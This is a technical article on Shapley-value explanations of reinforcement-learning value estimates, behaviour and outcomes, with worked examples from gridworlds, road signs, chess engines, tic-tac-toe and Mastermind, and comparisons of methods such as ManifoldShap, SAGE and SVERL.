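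A range check would catch the output of 29, because the car earns 10 for arriving and loses at least 1 for moving, so no return can exceed 9. But outputs of $a = 9$ and $b = 4$ would pass the check and still give attributions of $+1$ and $-1.5$. Only the difference between $a$ and $b$ matters, so equal errors in both would cancel out. With $n$ features, every coalition except the empty and full ones can require composite states, so $2^n - 2$ payoffs could contain such errors.

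### Taking pieces off a chessboard

In chess, removing a feature often leaves a valid state with a true value. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) treats the pieces on a board as the players in the Shapley game and removes those outside each coalition. It mainly uses Stockfish 17.1, an engine that combines a learned evaluation with a search through future moves. The engine's output serves the same purpose as a critic's estimate, although the search can correct some errors that a network alone would make.

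Stockfish reports an advantage $s$ in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Spinnato converts this into a probability that White wins:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,s}}$$

The kings stay on the board in every coalition because the engine can't evaluate a position without them. The side to move and the castling rights also stay the same. With only the kings left the game is a draw, so the baseline probability is 0.5. An advantage of one pawn gives a probability of about 0.59. The program evaluates up to 10,000 altered boards per position, spending at most 0.1 seconds on each.

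Some of these boards are illegal. For example, a white rook may face the black king with a black bishop between them and White to move. Removing the bishop leaves Black in check on White's turn, which the rules don't allow. The program then gives the move to Black, so the change in payoff reflects both the loss of the bishop and the change of turn. If changing the turn doesn't make the board legal, the program assigns it a payoff of 0.5 so that the calculation can continue. This treats the position as a draw, although it has no true value.

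The examples mostly agree with chess knowledge. In one position, a white rook with open lines contributes 0.56 to White's side, while a black rook trapped behind pawns contributes only 0.32 to Black's. In another, a black queen pinned by a white bishop scores poorly, and the bishop ranks as White's second-best piece. In a third, which is completely winning for Black, White's pawn on f4 receives an attribution that favours Black because it blocks checkmates that White would have on several of the altered boards. Spinnato presents this as a useful pattern for students, even when White can't exploit it in the actual game.

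The pawn also illustrates the main limitation Spinnato acknowledges, that each attribution averages over many different boards and so doesn't tell a player what would happen if only that piece disappeared. Many of the altered boards may also be unreachable from the original position. In a game between Khismatullin and Eljanov, the best move was a quiet king move, but the method couldn't credit the king because it never removes the king.

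The Shapley weights show how far these averages move from the original position. Every coalition size has the same total weight, so removing a piece from the complete board gets only $1/n$ of the weight in that piece's attribution. Spinnato gives about 14 pieces, excluding the kings, as the practical limit, with a computing time of around five minutes. With 14 pieces, that removal has a weight of $1/14$, and half of the weight falls on boards that lack at least seven of the other thirteen pieces.

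Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, use only the actual removal. If $E(P)$ is the engine's evaluation of position $P$, the value of piece $x$ is

$$v_x = E(P) - E(P \setminus x)$$

They attribute this definition to Spinnato, but he warns that his attributions don't measure it. The two can differ greatly. Suppose White has two queens against a bare king, and either queen is enough to win. Removing one leaves the probability of winning at 1, so each queen has a single-removal value of 0. Their Shapley values are 0.25 each, which add up to the rise from 0.5 with neither queen to 1 with both.

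Removing a single piece stays closer to real play, because each altered board is one piece away from a position in an actual game. It also needs only one extra evaluation per piece, but the resulting values need not add up to any particular total. Tang and colleagues computed about 12 million of these values for each of two collections of grandmaster-level games, and trained a network to predict them from the board. On the better collection, its average error was about 0.65 pawns. The network predicts a value of 4.53 pawns for one black bishop when White's pawns block it, and 9.5 pawns for another on the same square when it supports an attack. The researchers exclude kings and skip any removal that produces an illegal board. These skipped removals and inconsistent engine runs left about 1% of the values uncomputed.

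Spinnato also compares Stockfish with Leela, an engine whose network learned by playing against itself. Both engines rate White as better in a position from a 2018 game, but a white rook gets a much larger attribution with Stockfish than with Leela. The engines may evaluate the real position differently, or they may differ on boards with most of the pieces missing. The attributions alone can't show which explanation is right.

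### Explanations that hide what a model uses

Off-manifold outputs can also mislead an auditor. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard et al., 2019) showed that a classifier can be built to base its decisions about real people entirely on race while race appears unimportant in both packages' explanations. An ordinary critic's marginal attributions could also understate a feature by accident, because the critic's outputs are unconstrained outside its training data.

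Conditional averaging avoids states that never occur, but it doesn't fully protect against manipulation through rare ones. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* tested this with two income models that made the same prediction for over 99% of test cases and differed mainly in unusual regions of the data. The conditional attribution to sex was less than half as large for one model as for the other. If a combination of known features is rare, its payoff averages over only a few unusual states, and the model's outputs there receive full weight. Conditional explanations of a critic have the same weakness in states that its policy seldom visits.

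### Restricting the queries

The same paper proposes Joint Baseline Shapley, which multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input. With a fixed reference state $r$, a coalition's payoff is

$$v_s(\mathcal{C}) = \hat V^\pi(s_{\mathcal{C}}, r_{\bar{\mathcal{C}}})\; p(s_{\mathcal{C}}, r_{\bar{\mathcal{C}}})$$

An impossible state has a density of zero, so the critic's output for it no longer matters. A classifier trained to distinguish real inputs from artificial ones estimates the density. Training it on a set of images took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate that estimates conditional averages.

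However, the method explains the product of value and density instead of the value itself. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives an example with two independent, normally distributed features and the model $f(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}$. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$, so the only feature that the model uses receives an attribution of zero.

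Visit frequencies can distort explanations of a critic in the same way. Suppose that on half of its journeys the car takes a different route of equal length from the first junction. The first sign then accounts for half of the signs it passes, and "left, 2 miles" for a quarter. If "left, 2 miles" is the reference, the attributions for the first sign add up to $8 \times 0.5 - 9 \times 0.25 = +1.75$, even though the first sign has the lower value.

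Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which leaves the model's output unchanged and discards composites outside a chosen region $\mathcal{Z}$. For the marginal expectation, the payoff becomes

$$v_s(\mathcal{C}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V^\pi(s_{\mathcal{C}}, S_{\bar{\mathcal{C}}}) \mid (s_{\mathcal{C}}, S_{\bar{\mathcal{C}}}) \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr]$$

The region might contain every state whose density exceeds some threshold, or the densest states that together account for 99.9% of the data. The analyst has to choose the region's size and needs a classifier to tell which states are in it. A smaller region gives more protection from bad extrapolation, but moves the results further from the unrestricted average.

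Taufiq and colleagues measured this trade-off with a model that uses only the first of two correlated features. They counted how often each method wrongly ranked the second feature as more important, then repeated the test after changing the model outside the region.

| Method | Wrong ranking, original model | Wrong ranking, changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted interventional average | 0% | over 50% |
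| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

With the original model, conditional averaging ranked the second feature first for more than 30% of the points. This comparison favours interventional methods, because any credit for correlation counts as a mistake. The second column also favours ManifoldShap, because the researchers changed the model only outside the region that the method uses. An analyst with a real critic doesn't know where the critic's outputs become unreliable.

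The road sign example shows how the choice of region can affect the attributions. Suppose "right, 2 miles" does exist, but on a road the car never takes. The table gives the attributions to direction and distance at the first junction for three regions.

| Signs in the region | Critic uses distance only | Critic uses direction only |
|---|---|---|
| The two that the car passes | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, −0.25 |
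| Those two and "right, 2 miles" | 0, −0.5 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| All four | 0, −0.5 | −0.5, 0 |

With only the visited signs, ManifoldShap gives the same result as conditional averaging and can't distinguish the two critics. Adding the third sign distinguishes them without using the critic's output for "left, 10 miles". An engineer can also check the critic on the added sign by driving the car there. The true value there is 9, which the distance-only critic outputs, while the direction-only critic outputs 8.

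## Which states should serve as the comparison?

Every attribution measures a difference from the baseline, which is an average over a chosen set of states. The prediction game uses the states the agent visits, and SHAP uses whatever background data the analyst supplies. Changing the set can change the explanation, even for the same state and critic.

In the original Gridworld-A, every episode starts in the bottom row, and the baseline for going north is 8.5. Now suppose that half of the episodes start in the middle row instead, with both columns still equally likely. An agent that always goes north passes through the middle row in every episode but through the bottom row in only half of them. Two thirds of the states it visits are therefore in the middle row, and the baseline becomes

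$$\tfrac13 \cdot 8 + \tfrac23 \cdot 9 \approx 8.667$$

The attribution to $y$ in state 1 moves from $-0.5$ to $8 - 8.667 = -0.667$ only because the agent is now usually in a better state. The critic still outputs 8 for state 1, and the agent still collects 8 from there.

Two sets of states with the same average value can also divide an estimate differently between the features. Suppose that episodes in the left column always start in the bottom row and episodes in the right column always start in the middle row. The agent then visits states 1, 3 and 4 equally often, so the baseline is again 8.667. But the column now gives some information about the row, and conditional averaging assigns $-0.583$ to $y$ and $-0.083$ to $x$.

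### Why this estimate rather than that one?

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* interprets attributions as answering the contrastive question of why the model output this number rather than its average. It adds that the average may not match any real case, so nobody who understood the situation would have expected it. In Gridworld-A, for instance, going north is worth either 8 or 9 from every square, so no square has the average value of 8.5.

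*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that, with marginal averaging, attributions against a background distribution are the average of the attributions against each state in it. In state 1, $y$ receives 0 against either bottom square and $-1$ against either middle square. The original $-0.5$ is the average of these two results, and no single comparison produces it.

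*The Explanation Game* (2019) traces disagreements between existing methods to their different reference distributions. It recommends writing down the contrastive question first, because that determines which references are relevant. *Do not explain without context* (2021) illustrates this with a linear credit-scoring model. When one customer is compared with all customers, their wages raise the score and their savings lower it. When the same customer is compared only with customers who repaid their loans, the attributions change, and the paper considers the new ones more useful to someone asking how to obtain credit. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) similarly treats competing reference distributions as answers to different questions.

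### The candidates

The table shows how the choice of comparison states affects the attributions in Gridworld-A. The critic outputs 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the middle row throughout, and $x$ always receives zero attribution.

| Comparison states | Share in bottom row | Baseline | $y$ in state 1 | $y$ in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy, all episodes start at the bottom | 1/2 | 8.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
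| Occupancy, half start in the middle row | 1/3 | 8.667 | −0.667 | +0.333 |
| Occupancy, discounted by 0.9 per step | 0.526 | 8.474 | −0.474 | +0.526 |
| Initial states | 1 | 8 | 0 | +1 (marginal only) |
| Old data from a randomly moving agent | 2/3 | 8.333 | −0.333 | +0.667 |
| State 3 alone | 0 | 9 | −1 (marginal only) | 0 |
| Occupancy, including terminal states | 1/3 | 5.667 | +2.333 | +3.333 |

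All rows except the second assume that episodes start at the bottom.

The occupancy distribution suits the question of how a state compares with those the agent usually encounters. It runs into difficulty in tasks that never end. If a robot walks to its workstation and stays there forever, the walk makes up a vanishing share of its experience. Its long-run frequency is zero, and conditional payoffs for those states are undefined. A discounted version avoids this by weighting each visit according to when it occurs:

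$$d_\gamma(s) \propto \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(S_t = s)$$

Every state that the agent can reach now has a positive weight, but early states count for more.

Comparing only with initial states shows how the agent's prospects have changed since the start. But conditional averaging fails for most later states because no initial state matches them. In Gridworld-A, no episode starts with $y = 2$, so the payoff for knowing $y$ in state 3 is undefined. Beechey and colleagues (2023) considered a related use of initial states, averaging attributions over them to produce a global summary. They preferred the occupancy distribution because using initial states would give those states too much attention, especially in tasks with no end.

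A replay buffer, which stores past experience for training, is often the most convenient source of states. Beechey and Şimşek point out that its contents come from a sequence of earlier policies, so its states follow a different distribution from the current policy's. In Gridworld-A, an agent that moves at random needs 12 moves on average to finish, 8 of them from the bottom row, while the trained agent needs 2. If a buffer contained equal numbers of episodes from both, six sevenths of its states would come from the random agent because its episodes last longer. Reweighting the old data can partly correct for this.

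*RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data has little effect if its distribution is close to that of the training data, but does not address larger shifts. That is reasonable for a fixed dataset, but an agent changes the distribution of its data as it learns.

A hand-picked reference state gives the most specific comparison. An engineer who sees an estimate drop suddenly could use the state just before the drop. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing background data to fit the question, and uses counterfactual points. For a critic, these might be similar states from which the agent went on to succeed. But comparing two different states requires marginal averaging or a placeholder, so the composite states may be impossible.

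Terminal states need separate treatment. No reward remains once an episode has ended, so their value is zero by definition. If the baseline in Gridworld-A included the square where each episode ends, it would fall to $(8 + 9 + 0)/3 = 5.667$, and the attribution to $y$ in state 1 would become $+2.333$. The bottom row would look like an advantage because the agent has not yet finished. Beechey and colleagues exclude terminal states in their 2023 example and in their 2025 definition of the payoff. An analyst should also check whether the background data include final observations. Training usually sets the value after the last step to zero without using the critic's output, so that output may be arbitrary for those observations.

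### Changes during training

Because the occupancy distribution depends on the policy, attributions can change during training even when the critic does not. For example, Q-learning can learn the optimal action values while the agent explores at random. Suppose a critic for Gridworld-A has learned these values, and an engineer then turns exploration off. The critic's outputs stay the same, but the agent now spends half of its time in the bottom row instead of two thirds, so the attribution to $y$ in state 1 changes from $-0.333$ to $-0.5$.

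If every output of the critic rises by 1, the baseline also rises by 1 and the attributions stay the same. A chart of attributions over training therefore can't show that the agent's expected return has risen by the same amount in every state.

An analyst can separate the effect of a new critic from the effect of new comparison states by explaining the new critic twice, first with the old comparison states and then with the new ones. The difference between the old explanation and the first new one comes from the critic, and the difference between the two new explanations comes from the comparison states. With conditional averaging, this works only if the old data include the state being explained.

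### Why the mean attribution is zero

With conditional averaging, as mentioned earlier, each feature's attributions average to zero over the states that the agent visits. The proof in Beechey and colleagues' 2025 paper first averages the payoff of a single coalition:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^\pi}\bigl[v_s(\mathcal{C})\bigr] = \sum_{s_{\mathcal{C}}} p^\pi(s_{\mathcal{C}})\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V^\pi(S) \mid S_{\mathcal{C}} = s_{\mathcal{C}}\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V^\pi(S)\bigr]$$

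The conditional expectation is the critic's average within a group of states that share the same known features. Weighting each group's average by how often the agent visits the group gives the overall average, whichever features are known. Let $w_{\mathcal{C}}$ be the Shapley weight of coalition $\mathcal{C}$. The mean attribution is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^\pi}\bigl[\phi_i(v_s)\bigr] = \sum_{\mathcal{C} \subseteq \mathcal{F} \setminus \{i\}} w_{\mathcal{C}}\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V^\pi(S)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V^\pi(S)\bigr]\Bigr) = 0$$

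For example, $y$ averages $\tfrac13(-0.667) + \tfrac23(0.333) = 0$ in the version of Gridworld-A where half of the episodes start in the middle row. According to the paper's main text, the result follows from efficiency, but efficiency implies only that the total over all features averages to zero. The argument above, which the paper uses in its appendix, covers each feature separately.

This proof does not work for marginal averaging. In the example of the two road signs, a critic could output 9 for the impossible sign "right, 2 miles" and 4 for "left, 10 miles". The payoff for knowing only the direction would then be 8.5 at the first junction and 6.5 at the second. These average 7.5, while the critic's average output is 8.5.

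The mean attributions are still zero. Direction receives $+1$ at the first junction and $-1$ at the second, and distance receives $-1.5$ and $+1.5$. Swapping the explained state with the reference state reverses the sign of every attribution. If both states come from the same distribution, each pair is equally likely in either order, so the attributions average to zero.

The cancellation can fail if the analyst draws each unknown feature separately instead of taking them all from one visited state. For the same critic, the baseline then falls to 7.5, and both features have a mean attribution of $+0.5$.

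It can also fail, with either conditional or marginal averaging, if the analyst fills in features from one set of states and averages the attributions over another. For example, if the background for Gridworld-A comes from the randomly moving agent and the analyst averages over the trained agent's states, the mean attribution to $y$ is $8.5 - 8.333 = +0.167$, because the trained agent spends more of its time in the middle row.

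A nonzero mean of this kind can be useful because it describes how one group of states differs from another. For example, an engineer might average over the states just before a robot falls and use its normal operation as the background. Beechey and colleagues leave open which distributions would give meaningful summaries. Their 2023 paper defined a feature's global contribution to a model's predictions as its mean attribution over the data. Their later result shows that this mean is zero when the payoffs are conditional averages over the same data.

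### Summaries that do not cancel

The usual alternative is the mean absolute attribution, which measures how far a feature typically moves the estimate in either direction. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, call this use of SHAP heuristic, because the scores have no direct connection to how well the model performs. Their own method, SAGE, divides the model's accuracy among its features instead. Applied to a critic with squared error, its characteristic function is

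$$v(\mathcal{C}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar V - G)^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(u(S_{\mathcal{C}}) - G)^2\bigr]$$

Here $G$ is the agent's actual return, $\bar V$ is the critic's average output, and $u(S_{\mathcal{C}})$ is the conditional average given the features in $\mathcal{C}$. The payoff is how much knowing those features reduces the error. Features that improve the forecast receive positive scores, and the scores add up to the critic's total improvement over always predicting $\bar V$.

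An analyst can also replace $G$ with the critic's own output. SAGE then divides the variance of the critic's estimates among the features, whether or not those estimates are correct. Covert and colleagues show that the two versions agree if the model outputs the exact conditional average of its target, which for a critic is the true expected return.

They differ when the critic is wrong. Suppose a critic for the original Gridworld-A adds 0.5 to every estimate in the left column and subtracts 0.5 from every estimate in the right, although the two columns have equal true values.

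| Summary | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attribution | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SAGE, compared with the critic's output | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SAGE, compared with the actual return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the last row shows that using $x$ makes the estimates worse. Covert and colleagues prove that SAGE values can't be negative for an exact model under squared error, so a clearly negative score is evidence of an error in the critic.

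SAGE values have been used similarly on bank marketing data. Shifting the month by one in the test set lowered the month's SAGE value well below what it was on correctly encoded data. Changing the units of call duration also produced a visible change. The SAGE values for a robot's critic could also change if a sensor began reporting in different units.

In another experiment, they retrained models on thousands of feature subsets and compared each model's performance with the total importance of its features. SAGE's correlation was the highest or nearly the highest of five methods on every dataset, but it ranged from 0.99 for bank marketing to 0.49 for handwritten digits. The experiment didn't include mean absolute attributions, the usual summary, so it doesn't show that SAGE is better than them.

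SAGE scores also depend on how the analyst removes features. SAGE's definition uses conditional averaging, but the experiments used marginal sampling. In the road-sign example, with a critic that uses only distance, the conditional version gives each feature 0.125, while the marginal version gives 0 to direction and 0.25 to distance. The scores also don't show which features an engineer could discard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns against using a global Shapley score to select features. Direction and distance both have positive conditional scores, yet an observer could lose either one and still predict the return just as accurately.

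All of these summaries weight states by how often they occur. Suppose a warning light comes on in one state out of 1,000 and lowers the estimate by 10. The light's attribution is $-9.99$ when it is on and $+0.01$ when it is off, so its mean absolute attribution is only about 0.02. A feature that moves every estimate up or down by 0.5 would rank far above it. An analyst looking for hazards should therefore also examine the largest attributions, or summarise the dangerous states separately.

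## Does explaining a value estimate explain the agent's policy or its performance?

Explaining a value estimate generally doesn't explain the agent's policy or its performance. A value attribution shows how much a feature changes a forecast of the agent's return, and that forecast always assumes that the agent sees the complete state when it acts. SVERL uses two more games to measure how the feature affects what the agent does and the return it collects. The players are again the features of one state, but the payoffs are different.

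### The behaviour game and the outcome game

The behaviour game explains the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A coalition's payoff is the average of that probability over the visited states that match the known features:

$$v^{\text{beh}}_{s,a}(\mathcal{C}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(a \mid S) \mid S_{\mathcal{C}} = s_{\mathcal{C}}\bigr] = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_{\mathcal{C}})\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

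This formula replaces the critic in the prediction game with the policy. The payoffs for all actions together form a policy $\pi_{\mathcal{C}}$ for an agent that knows only the features in $\mathcal{C}$. Beechey and colleagues show that, under squared error, $\pi_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the closest approximation of $\pi$ that uses only those features. If actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint, any exact action usually has probability zero, so the game explains the policy's mean action instead.

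The outcome game explains the return that the agent obtains from $s$. Its payoff is

$$v^{\text{out}}_s(\mathcal{C}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr], \qquad \mu(a \mid s_t) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\mathcal{C}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } s_t = s \\ \pi(a \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent has partial information whenever it is in $s$ and full information in every other state. Any change in the return therefore comes from what the agent does in $s$. If $\pi_{\mathcal{C}}$ gives some probability to an action that is unavailable in $s$, the analyst drops that action and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

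When all features are known, the outcome game and the prediction game with an exact critic have the same payoff, $V_\pi(s)$, but they differ for smaller coalitions. Hiding a feature in the outcome game can change the agent's action and therefore its return. In the prediction game, the policy stays fixed, and hiding a feature only makes an observer less sure which state the agent is in. The observer may even use information that the agent ignores. For example, a passenger can use the distance on a road sign to forecast the arrival time while the car follows only the sign's arrow.

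### Three explanations of two road signs

The three explanations can differ widely, as the road-sign example shows. At the first junction, the sign reads "right, 10 miles" and the car turns right, although a left turn would reach the destination by an equally long route. At the second, the sign reads "left, 2 miles". Turning left there reaches the destination, while turning right takes the car off the map and ends the episode. Each action gives a reward of -1, and reaching the destination gives a reward of 10.

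| Sign | Explanation | Both features known | Neither known | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | Behaviour (turning right) | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Right, 10 miles | Outcome | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, 10 miles | Prediction | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | Behaviour (turning left) | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | Outcome | 9 | 4 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
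| Left, 2 miles | Prediction | 9 | 8.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

For behaviour at the first junction, a car that knows neither feature is equally likely to be at either sign, so it turns right with probability 0.5. Either feature identifies the junction and raises the probability to 1:

$$\phi^{\text{beh}}_{\text{direction}} = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = +0.25$$

For the outcome at the second junction, a car that knows neither feature turns left half of the time and collects 9, and turns right the other half and collects −1, an average of 4. With either feature it turns left and collects 9:

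$$\phi^{\text{out}}_{\text{direction}} = \tfrac12(9 - 4) + \tfrac12(9 - 9) = +2.5$$

The prediction attributions are the same as in earlier sections. At the first junction, either feature alone lowers the forecast from 8.5 to 8, so the two share the −0.5 difference equally.

The arrow at the first junction therefore makes the car turn right, makes no difference to its return, and lowers the forecast. The −0.25 does not mean that the arrow harms the car. At the second junction all the attributions are positive, but the outcome attributions are ten times as large as the prediction attributions. Identifying the junction adds 5 to the return of a car that would otherwise guess, but it raises the forecast by only 0.5, because the forecaster assumes that the car will turn left anyway.

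Behaviour and outcome attributions have a simple connection if the agent can't return to $s$ and every action is available there. The outcome payoff is then the average of the action values in $s$, weighted by $\pi_{\mathcal{C}}$. These values are fixed numbers, so linearity gives

$$\phi_i(v^{\text{out}}_s) = \sum_a Q_\pi(s,a)\,\phi_i(v^{\text{beh}}_{s,a})$$

At the second junction, direction raises the probability of turning left by 0.25 and lowers that of turning right by the same amount, so the expected return rises by $9 \times 0.25 - (-1) \times 0.25 = 2.5$. At the first junction, both turns are worth 8, so the two terms cancel. A feature can strongly influence behaviour without changing the expected return if it only moves probability between equally good actions.

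A feature's contribution to the return also depends on which actions it makes more or less likely. At one square in Gridworld-C, another small grid from Beechey and colleagues' 2023 paper, knowing the x coordinate raises the probability of the best move more than knowing the y coordinate does. Yet the two contribute equally to the return, because knowing x also makes the worst move more likely. Judging the features only by the probability of the best move would therefore overstate x's contribution to the return.

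### A board where every value attribution is zero

A tic-tac-toe player who makes no mistakes can always force a draw. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent that plays optimally as X against a perfect opponent, with a reward of −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In one position, O has two marks in a line, and X must block the third square or lose.

Every board this agent visits leads to a draw, so the value is 0 on all of them. Each coalition's payoff in the prediction game is therefore an average of zeros, and all nine squares receive an attribution of zero. This is correct, since nothing on the board helps an observer predict a result that never varies. But the attributions do not show the threat that determines the agent's move.

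In the outcome game, by contrast, the two squares holding O's marks receive the largest attributions. If the agent can't see those marks, it acts as it would on a mixture of boards, some of which call for a different move, so it sometimes fails to block and loses.

The zeros also depend on the comparison states. Suppose the analyst kept the optimal value function but took the comparison boards from an agent that sometimes moves at random. Some of those boards would already be lost, with a value of −1, so the baseline would fall below 0. The attributions on the original board would then sum to a positive number. They would describe how much better this board is than the average comparison board, but they still wouldn't explain the need to block.

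### One episode of Mastermind

Tic-tac-toe is an extreme case because its value function is constant. Beechey and colleagues also follow an agent through a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, where the three explanations differ at first and later agree. The hidden code is AA, AB, BA or BB, and the agent has three guesses. After each wrong guess, it loses 1 point and receives two clues. The position clue counts correct letters in the right place, and the misplaced clue counts those in the wrong place. The features are the entries on the game board, including the empty ones.

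In the example the code is AB, and the agent guesses AA, then BA, then AB.

| Board | Expected return | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | −1 | Empty bottom row, positive | All zero | Empty bottom row, negative |
| After AA | −0.5 | Position clue, positive | Position clue, positive | Position clue, negative |
| After AA and BA | 0 | Last guess and its clues, positive | Last guess and its clues, positive | Last guess and its clues, positive |

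On the empty board, the first guess will go in the bottom row. That row's emptiness shows that the game has just begun, so the agent guesses AA next and the expected return is at its lowest. The outcome attributions are zero because all four codes are equally good first guesses, so an agent that couldn't see the board would have the same expected return if it chose another code.

After the first guess, the position clue is 1, which leaves two possible codes, AB and BA. The agent needs the clue to choose sensibly between the remaining options, so the clue improves both its behaviour and its return. However, a clue of 0 would have identified the code as BB and guaranteed success on the next guess. A clue of 1 is worse than that, so its prediction attribution is negative.

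Despite that negative number, the agent's expected return of −0.5 is slightly above average, because the baseline is −0.625 given how often the agent sees each board. The other features' contributions must therefore more than offset that of the position clue. On the last board, the clues leave AB as the only possibility. They determine the guess, secure the return and raise the forecast to its maximum, so the three explanations agree.

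Whether the attributions agree depends on the state. An analyst who checked only the last board could have concluded that value attributions are a good substitute for the other two.

### Hiding features in one state or in every state

The outcome game above is local, because it hides features only in the state that the analyst is explaining. The 2023 paper also has a global version, in which the agent lacks the same features everywhere:

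$$v^{\text{global}}_s(\mathcal{C}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathcal{C}}}\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr], \qquad \Phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^\pi}\bigl[\phi_i(v^{\text{global}}_s)\bigr]$$

The first formula still gives one set of attributions per starting state, and the second averages them over the states the original agent visits. Unlike prediction attributions with conditional averaging, outcome attributions need not average to zero, because their baseline is the return of an agent that acts without information rather than an average over states.

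Gridworld-B illustrates both versions. An agent starts in one of two bottom squares, state 1 on the left or state 2 on the right. It has to go east from state 1, and from state 2 it goes north through states 3 and 4 to the goal. The rewards are the same as in Gridworld-A, so states 1 to 4 are worth 6, 7, 8 and 9. An agent that knows neither coordinate goes north with probability $6/7$ and east with probability $1/7$, since one in seven of its usual moves is to the east.

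In state 1, going north achieves nothing. An agent without information needs seven attempts on average to leave the square, and its return falls from 6 to 0. Knowing $x$ restores the full 6. Knowing only $y$, the agent goes east a third of the time and gets 4. The local attributions are

$$\phi_x = \tfrac12(6 - 0) + \tfrac12(6 - 4) = 4 \qquad \phi_y = \tfrac12(4 - 0) + \tfrac12(6 - 6) = 2$$

In the prediction game, by contrast, the same coordinates receive about −1.19 and −0.52, because state 1 is the worst square the agent visits. Knowing its position helps the agent most in this state, even though that information lowers the forecast.

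In state 2, the y coordinate has a negative outcome attribution because east is the wrong move there, and the agent goes east more often when it knows only that it is in the bottom row than when it has no information. The table gives the attributions for both versions, calculated from the layout in the 2025 paper.

| State | Share of visits | Local: $x$, $y$ | Global: $x$, $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
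| 1 | 1/7 | 4, 2 | 4.5, 2 |
| 2 | 2/7 | 0.33, −0.17 | 0.5, 0 |
| 3 | 2/7 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.17, 0.17 |
| 4 | 2/7 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.08, 0.08 |
| Average | | 0.71, 0.29 | 0.86, 0.36 |

In the global version, the negative effect of $y$ in state 2 disappears. Knowing the row still misleads the agent in that square, but it helps in the next two squares, and the effects cancel.

Beechey and colleagues report global contributions of 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$. These are larger than the averages in the table, so their exact size is somewhat uncertain, but $x$ contributes more than twice as much as $y$ in both sets of figures.

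The local version suits a question about one decision, and the global version suits an engineer who wants to know which sensor the agent most needs. However, the global values describe how the agent reacts to losing a sensor without retraining, and an agent trained without that sensor might learn to manage without it.

### Is there really no relation?

In 2023, Beechey and colleagues wrote that explanations of value functions have "no relation to the performance or behaviour of an agent". They argued that an agent that can't observe a feature will probably act differently and obtain a different return, while the prediction game still predicts the return of the original policy. This argument supports the narrower conclusion that value attributions don't measure a feature's effect on behaviour or performance. It doesn't show that value attributions are unrelated in practice to attributions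 for behaviour or performance.

Their broadest evidence comes from a randomly generated grid with 80 states, where they compared value and outcome attributions for both coordinates in every state and found persistent differences. The two kinds of attribution could still be correlated despite these differences. But in the simpler Gridworld-A example, value attributions can be non-zero when outcome attributions are zero, and the reverse can happen in tic-tac-toe, so neither can serve as a general substitute for the other.

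The researchers have since changed their position. The first version of their longer paper, from May 2025, defines separate games for explaining behaviour, performance and value estimation. The later version calls performance "outcomes" and value estimation "predictions". The 2023 paper called earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning incorrect or incomplete. The 2025 paper treats studies that ran SHAP on value functions as explanations of predictions with marginal averaging, and considers them legitimate as long as nobody reads them as explanations of behaviour. Between the papers, the researchers changed the question that the prediction game's attributions are meant to answer, but hardly changed the game's mathematics.

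The 2025 paper contains an example where value attributions match behaviour perfectly. In the game with two dice, the best policy keeps every 5 and 6 and re-rolls everything else. In all 36 states, a die has a negative attribution if and only if the policy re-rolls it. Beechey and colleagues suggest that prediction attributions might help guide an agent by identifying features it should change.

The match makes intuitive sense because a low die lowers the forecast compared with a typical one, and re-rolling replaces it with a random one. Few environments let an agent replace a single feature like this. In Gridworld-A, the sign of the y coordinate's attribution doesn't predict the agent's move. The agent moves north from both the bottom and middle rows, which changes its y coordinate, but the attribution is negative in the bottom row and positive in the middle row.

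### Agents that act on the critic

A Q-learning agent usually chooses the action with the highest estimated value. These estimates then determine the policy, so explaining them seems to reveal something about the agent's behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint that introduced Counterfactual Shapley Values, similarly argues that SVERL can't answer why an agent prefers one action to another.

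The objection is right about differences in $Q$, but it does not justify explanations of $V$. On the tic-tac-toe board, $V$ is 0, as it is everywhere else, while $Q$ is 0 for the blocking move and −1 for any other. On boards without a threat, many pairs of moves are equally good. Explaining the difference in $Q$ between blocking and another move can therefore identify the features that make blocking necessary, provided the analyst handles boards where one of the moves is illegal.

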